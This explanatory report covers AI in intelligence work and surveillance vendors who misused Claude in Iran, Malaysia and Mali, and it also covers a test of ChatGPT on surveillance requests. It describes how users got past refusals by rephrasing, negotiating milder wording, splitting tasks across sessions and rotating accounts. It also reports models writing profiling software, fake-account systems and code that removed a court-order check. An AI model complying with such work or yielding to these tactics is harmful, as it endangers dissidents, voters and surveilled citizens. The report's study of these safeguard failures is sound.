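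Intelligence professionals mostly expect people to remain necessary. *The Digital Case Officer*, a 2025 study by SCSP, an American think tank that works on technology and national security, proposes that AI handle the early stages of recruitment, in hundreds of conversations at once. In its fictional example, software befriends a frustrated researcher on a message board, and a human officer takes over when the researcher seems willing to talk further. The study insists that an accountable person make the final decision to recruit. Without limits, software might exploit a personal tragedy in a way that an officer would refuse to, and it would be unclear who was responsible if the operation went wrong.

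The scam compounds had divided labour in a similar way for commercial reasons. A mistake in the last conversation could waste weeks of work, so they assigned that conversation to their most skilled staff.

SCSP also argues that an algorithm cannot build the trust that persuades someone to betray their country. The WhatsApp experiment weakens this claim, since people trusted the model more than the human. But installing a free app is far less risky than informing on an army unit, which can get someone killed, and no ethical experiment could come close to those stakes.

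Mulligan's argument is better because it would hold even if machines became excellent companions. If AI makes technical collection cheap for everyone, the advantage will lie in what only insiders know, such as a leader's intentions. Paid sources can also use a language model to invent plausible reports, so somebody has to test a source's reliability over time. The same applies to a private intelligence firm that pays for information by chat. If it uses a model to flatter its sources, it might end up paying for reports that another model invented.

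Mulligan also expects convincing fakes to make people trust electronic messages less and face-to-face meetings more. Approaches by message would then fail more often, and firms would have to send someone in person again. Czybik's phishing experiment suggests that this wariness may be slow to develop. Recipients had received a warning and training material one to three weeks earlier, and one in ten still clicked on the software's personalised emails.

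## Surveillance vendors that used Claude, 2026

The operator who tried to recruit informants in Syria also used Claude to draft sales brochures for surveillance platforms, and others in the trade used it to build such platforms. Anthropic described several of them in its September 2026 threat report, which covers misuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The clearest commercial cases are a vendor that sorted social media users in Iran and the Gulf, an Istanbul company accused of selling election manipulation in Malaysia, and a consultant who built a phone-interception system for Mali's intelligence service.

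Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose product these people misused. Only Anthropic could read what they typed, and it published web domains and account names that outsiders can check. But it chose the cases and calls them notable rather than typical, so they don't show how common such work is. It also has an interest in looking vigilant, and it usually can't see what users do with Claude's output.

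### Sorting people in Iran and the Gulf

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial platform to analyse social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region. Anthropic attributes the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor, or to someone acting for it. It names no customer but thinks the buyers were probably Arabic speakers in the Gulf. The platform's briefings, which looked like official government documents in formal Arabic, broke opinion down by Gulf nationality and recommended counter-arguments.

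The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time. Claude returned each author's location, political leaning and social group (urban, rural, young, clerical, military or diaspora), with a confidence rating for each finding. The platform also marked people in the diaspora as supporters or opponents of the government. Cambridge Analytica had needed a quiz and access to Facebook data to score people, whereas this method needed only their posts. The method replaced analysts who could read the posts in the original language.

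Anthropic published no test of how often the labels were right. As with matching accounts, most of the people flagged as opponents could be mislabelled if real opponents were rare. If 5 percent of 100,000 users opposed the government and the software correctly labelled 90 percent of both opponents and non-opponents, it would flag 4,500 real opponents and 9,500 other people. Such errors would do little harm in advertising, but a security service might question the wrongly flagged people at the airport.

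Claude also wrote posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for people who were probably fake, some supporting the Iranian government and some opposing it. The user had prepared more than 255 invented accounts. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories found an S2T brochure in leaked files from the Colombian military. The brochure advertised fake accounts that could enter private WhatsApp and Telegram groups and collect their membership lists, followed by phishing and the hacking of devices. The user's invented accounts would suit the work of entering groups and collecting lists.

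Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used the later steps on real targets. The resemblance to the brochure supports the link to S2T but doesn't show that the advertised product worked, since vendors exaggerate, as Aaron Barr of HBGary Federal did.

### Election manipulation in Malaysia

The platform that Anthropic linked to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, offered customers a whole influence campaign. It posed as a defence against disinformation, but its own documentation advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". Claude helped to build most of it:

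- Profiles of voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, which drew on census data and millions of voter records and concentrated on race, religion and royalty.
- Software to run about a thousand fake accounts on X, each of which behaved like an ordinary user for a while before joining a campaign.
- A fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, which rewrote real Malaysian reporting under invented bylines and republished Russian and Chinese state media as independent local journalism.
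- Dossiers containing invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups.

HBGary Federal and its partners had only proposed a forged document, and Psy-Group had needed staff to write its avatars' posts. Here the software did much of the writing, and Claude also did the work of the programmers who would otherwise have built it.

Anthropic does not identify the customers. Someone asked for a million artificial views on Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's account, but Anthropic does not say that he requested or knew about them. The operators also sought a contract with the national regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), but Anthropic found no evidence that they got one.

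The campaign seems to have had little effect. Anthropic placed it in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence campaign spreads. In that category, material appears on several platforms but no real community takes it up. The operators' dashboard recorded figures in the millions for a senior official's account, but Anthropic couldn't verify them. A thousand accounts would also have been spread thinly, at four or five per constituency.

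BBS Bilisim denied any "involvement, knowledge, or approval". Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026) reports that the company was reviewing whether people formerly associated with it had used its name or digital assets, and that it promised to file a criminal complaint once it had initial findings. Former associates may have been responsible. Outsiders can inspect the fake accounts and the news site, but the link to BBS Bilisim rests largely on evidence that only Anthropic holds.

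### The regulator's investigation

Two days after Anthropic's report, politicians from Malaysia's Barisan Nasional coalition were calling for a joint investigation and stronger laws against AI disinformation, according to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026). The MCMC, the regulator the operators had wanted as a customer, was responsible for investigating.

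In November the communications ministry told parliament that the MCMC was asking Anthropic for details that would show who was behind the operation. *Malasia pide explicaciones a Anthropic por el presunto uso de su IA* (Vila Camino, 2026) also reports that the digital ministry was drafting a law on AI governance. The Star's *MCMC seeks details from Anthropic over alleged AI use in political manipulation* (2026) describes the operation as foreign-linked. The alleged seller was foreign, but a customer who wanted more views for Malaysia's prime minister may well have been Malaysian.

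By 23 November, more than ten weeks after the report came out, the investigation had stalled. *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (Morden, 2026) reports that the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, blamed the lack of a reply from Anthropic. When a member of parliament objected that her answer was identical to one from 11 November, she said she could add to it only if there were new developments.

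Anthropic may have good reasons for caution, since US law restricts when a company can hand over its users' communications. It might also hesitate to give a government evidence about a campaign that appeared to favour that government. Even without Anthropic's help, the MCMC could ask X about the accounts and search its own correspondence for the operators' sales approach.

### One consultant and Mali's phone networks

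The most extensive case was in Mali, where a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, built a system called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service, the Agence Nationale de la Sécurité d'État. It monitors all three national mobile operators, which together have roughly 25 million SIM cards. Lakana 360 collects call records, text messages and voice calls directly from the networks, whereas Hewlett-Packard's investigators had to deceive phone companies to get records on a few dozen people.

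Claude did the work of an engineering team, helping to design and write the software. This included functions that recognise a speaker's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match individuals with the national biometric register. Anthropic did not find Claude analysing the intercepted material. The platform uses other language models, running on its own machines, to write a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. The service can therefore produce files as it wants them instead of preparing 25 million in advance.

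Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records. The Lakana 360 platform originally checked for one, but the consultant had that step removed from the component that wrote dossiers. The check was off by default, and the system could keep the data indefinitely. A phone company's lawyer might have objected to an improper request or leaked it, but the safeguard in Lakana 360 was a few lines of software. Anthropic does not mention any refusal when the consultant asked to remove them.

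The intelligence service has deployed the platform, but Anthropic reports no arrest resulting from it. The platform still poses a clear risk, because Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting journalists, opposition figures and members of civil-society groups. Someone on a watch list would probably never learn why they were on it.

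### From 155,216 tweets to 39 accounts

State agencies did similar work without a vendor. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units that it ties with high confidence to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security forces. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. It used Claude to run a network analysis of 155,216 tweets, which identified 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor.

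Team Themis never attempted relationship mapping on this scale. At ten seconds a tweet, one person would need about 430 hours, or 11 working weeks, just to read the material. Anthropic doesn't say how the unit ranked the accounts or how many of the 39 belonged to influential people. The errors described earlier, such as merging two people with the same surname, would apply here too, with much worse consequences. Both units fed a shared system called Arman, where a person's file had an "action" tab and fields for their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts.

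Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, argues that AI is making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* reports his view and the example of a Chinese religious-affairs office that now produces thousands of investigations a month, work that used to take many teams of analysts. Most targets in Anthropic's cases do come from groups these governments were already watching, such as Uyghurs and Iranian exiles.

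The earlier formula suggests that this will change, because a lower cost per person makes less important people worth investigating. Some cases support this. One Chinese user had Claude name ten private citizens for what the police call "control", which includes intercepting people on their way to file complaints. But Chinese police were doing this long before they had language models. Mali is better evidence against Klein's view, since a system that covers every SIM card doesn't start from a list of suspects.

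### Similar vendors elsewhere

OpenAI had found a comparable operation more than a year earlier. In February 2025, it banned accounts that it attributed to China, according to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026). The account holders had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human-rights protests on social media, and to draft sales material promising that the results would reach Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. OpenAI gave little detail on whether its automatic filters had caught any of this.

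GoLaxy, a Beijing company, had compiled profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures, according to documents that Vanderbilt University researchers disclosed in August 2025. The documents describe software that writes tailored posts for invented accounts, partly with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GoLaxy denied the central claims, and there was no public evidence that it had run a campaign in the United States. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have cut off GoLaxy's access.

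Some of this work was much less impressive. Anthropic has medium confidence that one Chinese contractor used Claude to write political briefings for government clients from 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day. One employee could read that many, so the contractor may have saved one or two salaries. In Kenya, a marketer used Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50, made to look like spontaneous opinion, and used the same template to promote retail brands. Anthropic found that the tweets never reached real people outside the network that posted them.

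### What Claude refused

Anthropic's usage policy forbids surveillance and profiling without consent, dossiers on activists and journalists, and networks of fake accounts, so all these users were breaking terms they had accepted. Enforcement of those terms begins with the model.

Claude's refusals depended heavily on wording. In the Malaysian case, it identified one dossier as political defamation and objected to language that openly described a psychological operation, so the user negotiated milder wording and carried on. It refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but accepted many of their requests for software to do the profiling.

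Anthropic admits that its safeguards were uneven. Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest for the Chinese user who later got the list of ten citizens, but complied when the user rephrased the request. It wrote daily briefings on dissidents for a local state security bureau over many sessions without intervention. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from another Iranian user, who was building malware to spy on people in Iran, but it was less consistent when the user split the work into small tasks over several sessions.

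If a model refuses nine requests in ten, a user who makes ten independent attempts will succeed at least once about 65 percent of the time, and one who learns from each refusal should do better. AI companies could count each account's failed attempts, as phone companies can with automated callers. An account that had received five refusals for surveillance work in a week would then go to a human reviewer, even if its sixth request looked innocent. Anthropic does not report how many refusals these accounts had received before it banned them.

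### What a ban can stop

Banning an account works best before the product is finished. S2T's supposed developer lost access to Claude during the pilot. The Malaysian operators lost access after they had built the thousand accounts, so X had to deal with those. In Mali, the ban stopped further design work, but the platform never relied on Claude to run, and Anthropic acknowledges that it could not affect the finished system.

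Opening another account is also easy. A Bangladeshi user who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts to evade limits and detection, and Anthropic expects the people behind the operation to try again. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but Iranian propagandists got in using foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location. An AI company could check the identity of customers who process other people's data in bulk, as ChoicePoint had to after its scandal, but checking everyone who uses its service for ordinary tasks would hardly be practical.

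Anthropic sometimes doesn't know who is using Claude. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports Anthropic's accusation that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly passed their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. One request contained surveillance footage of a person being tracked. The user was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and presumably didn't know that an American company would receive the footage. Anthropic can ban the account that forwards such requests, but the user will still have an account with the Chinese company.

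Companies can make bans more useful by telling one another about them. Anthropic found the Kenyan marketer through a tip from OpenAI, which had noticed a repeat offender on its own service. After banning the S2T account, Anthropic gave identifying details to partners who track surveillance vendors. This sharing works among companies that cooperate, but it is voluntary, and the Malaysian regulator's complaint suggests that a government outside it can wait a long time.

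Anthropic's safeguards and bans don't affect someone who runs a freely downloadable model. Klein told Axios that Anthropic had seen some users move to such models when its safeguards or bans created too much friction, which suggests that the controls do hinder some users. How much they hinder a vendor depends on how much better Claude is than the free models. The surveillance cases involved only Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, not Anthropic's strongest models. If free models can now do the same work, a ban delays a vendor by little more than the time it takes to switch.

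### Asking ChatGPT for help with surveillance

Vendors who planned to start with a different chatbot would probably have got a good deal of help. Between March and May 2026, Hussain tested ChatGPT with 110 requests in seven categories, including planning camera networks, profiling individuals and writing surveillance software. The results came out in October. ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of 55 plainly worded requests (60 percent) and 40 of 55 that used known tricks for getting round safeguards, or 73 of 110 overall.

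Several of the plain requests resembled things a private intelligence firm might want. ChatGPT described how to start from a name and a city and work out someone's likely address and daily routine. It also specified a product that would covertly profile employees, estimating who was likely to resign or file a complaint. The results varied by type of request:

| Type of request | Requests | Share that got substantial help |
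|---|---|---|
| Systems combining several kinds of surveillance | 12 | 92 percent |
| Cameras, sensors and other infrastructure | 15 | 80 percent |
| Profiling or locating individuals | 17 | 71 percent |
| Inferring private traits | 16 | 69 percent |
| Surveillance software | 17 | 65 percent |
| Automated monitoring | 15 | 53 percent |
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 44 percent |

These percentages come from so few requests that one more refusal in the first row would lower its figure by eight points. Hussain also chose the requests by trial and error to show what kinds of help ChatGPT might give, so the results don't measure how often it helps people who ask about surveillance in general. Each request ran once, and one person judged all the answers. Two AI models graded the answers separately and agreed with that person 85 to 96 percent of the time. ChatGPT's public website did not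 show which version was answering, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

The low score for disinformation fits Anthropic's experience that models are better at recognising bad intentions than dangerous tools. The purpose of a fake news article is usually clear from the request, whereas a network of 500 cameras could be for a railway or a secret police force. Hussain also found a few answers that refused in words but still supplied usable code. Two standard programs for grading harmful answers rated these as harmless, so a company that relied on such programs would miss some failures.

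Hussain accepts that much of this information is already in manuals and on forums, but argues that the chatbot gathers it in one place, fits it to the user's situation and answers follow-up questions. This applies the argument about practical obscurity to technical knowledge. It is plausible, particularly for a user with little training, but Hussain did not test it by comparing ChatGPT with an ordinary web search.

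### Testing models before release

Paleka and colleagues propose profiling tests before a model is released. Hussain wants regulators to consider requiring companies to publish regular risk assessments that cover whether a model gives practical help with systems the law bans or restricts. Hussain also asks for independent audits and for public chatbots to show which version is answering.

A profiling test would cover the kind of work S2T's platform did, since it could measure how well a model infers someone's politics from 25 posts. It would have missed the Malian case, where Claude wrote software and other models wrote the dossiers. Testing whether a model can write such software wouldn't help much either, because any model useful to a phone company or a bank can. Testing what the model does when the purpose becomes clear would be more useful. For example, a tester could ask it to build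 a phone-records system for a police force and then, several sessions later, to remove the check for a court order. A company could run that test before release and publish the result.

The law requires little of this. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring and, with exceptions, real-time face recognition by police in public places. Hussain notes that these bans may not cover a chatbot that explains how to build such a system. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security. It requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and its code of practice singles out four: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Mass surveillance is not among them, though the Malaysian platform might count as harmful manipulation.

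Export law covers surveillance vendors more directly. Under EU rules from 2021, a company needs a licence to export certain interception equipment. If it knows that an unlisted surveillance product is meant for internal repression or serious human-rights abuses, it must tell the authorities. A European vendor that wanted to sell Mali something like Lakana 360 would probably have had to apply for a licence. The consultant apparently lived in Bamako, so had nothing to export. Claude is a general-purpose product, while the rules cover items specially designed for covert surveillance. Governments that once had to buy such a system abroad, where a licensing office might refuse the export, can now have one built at home.
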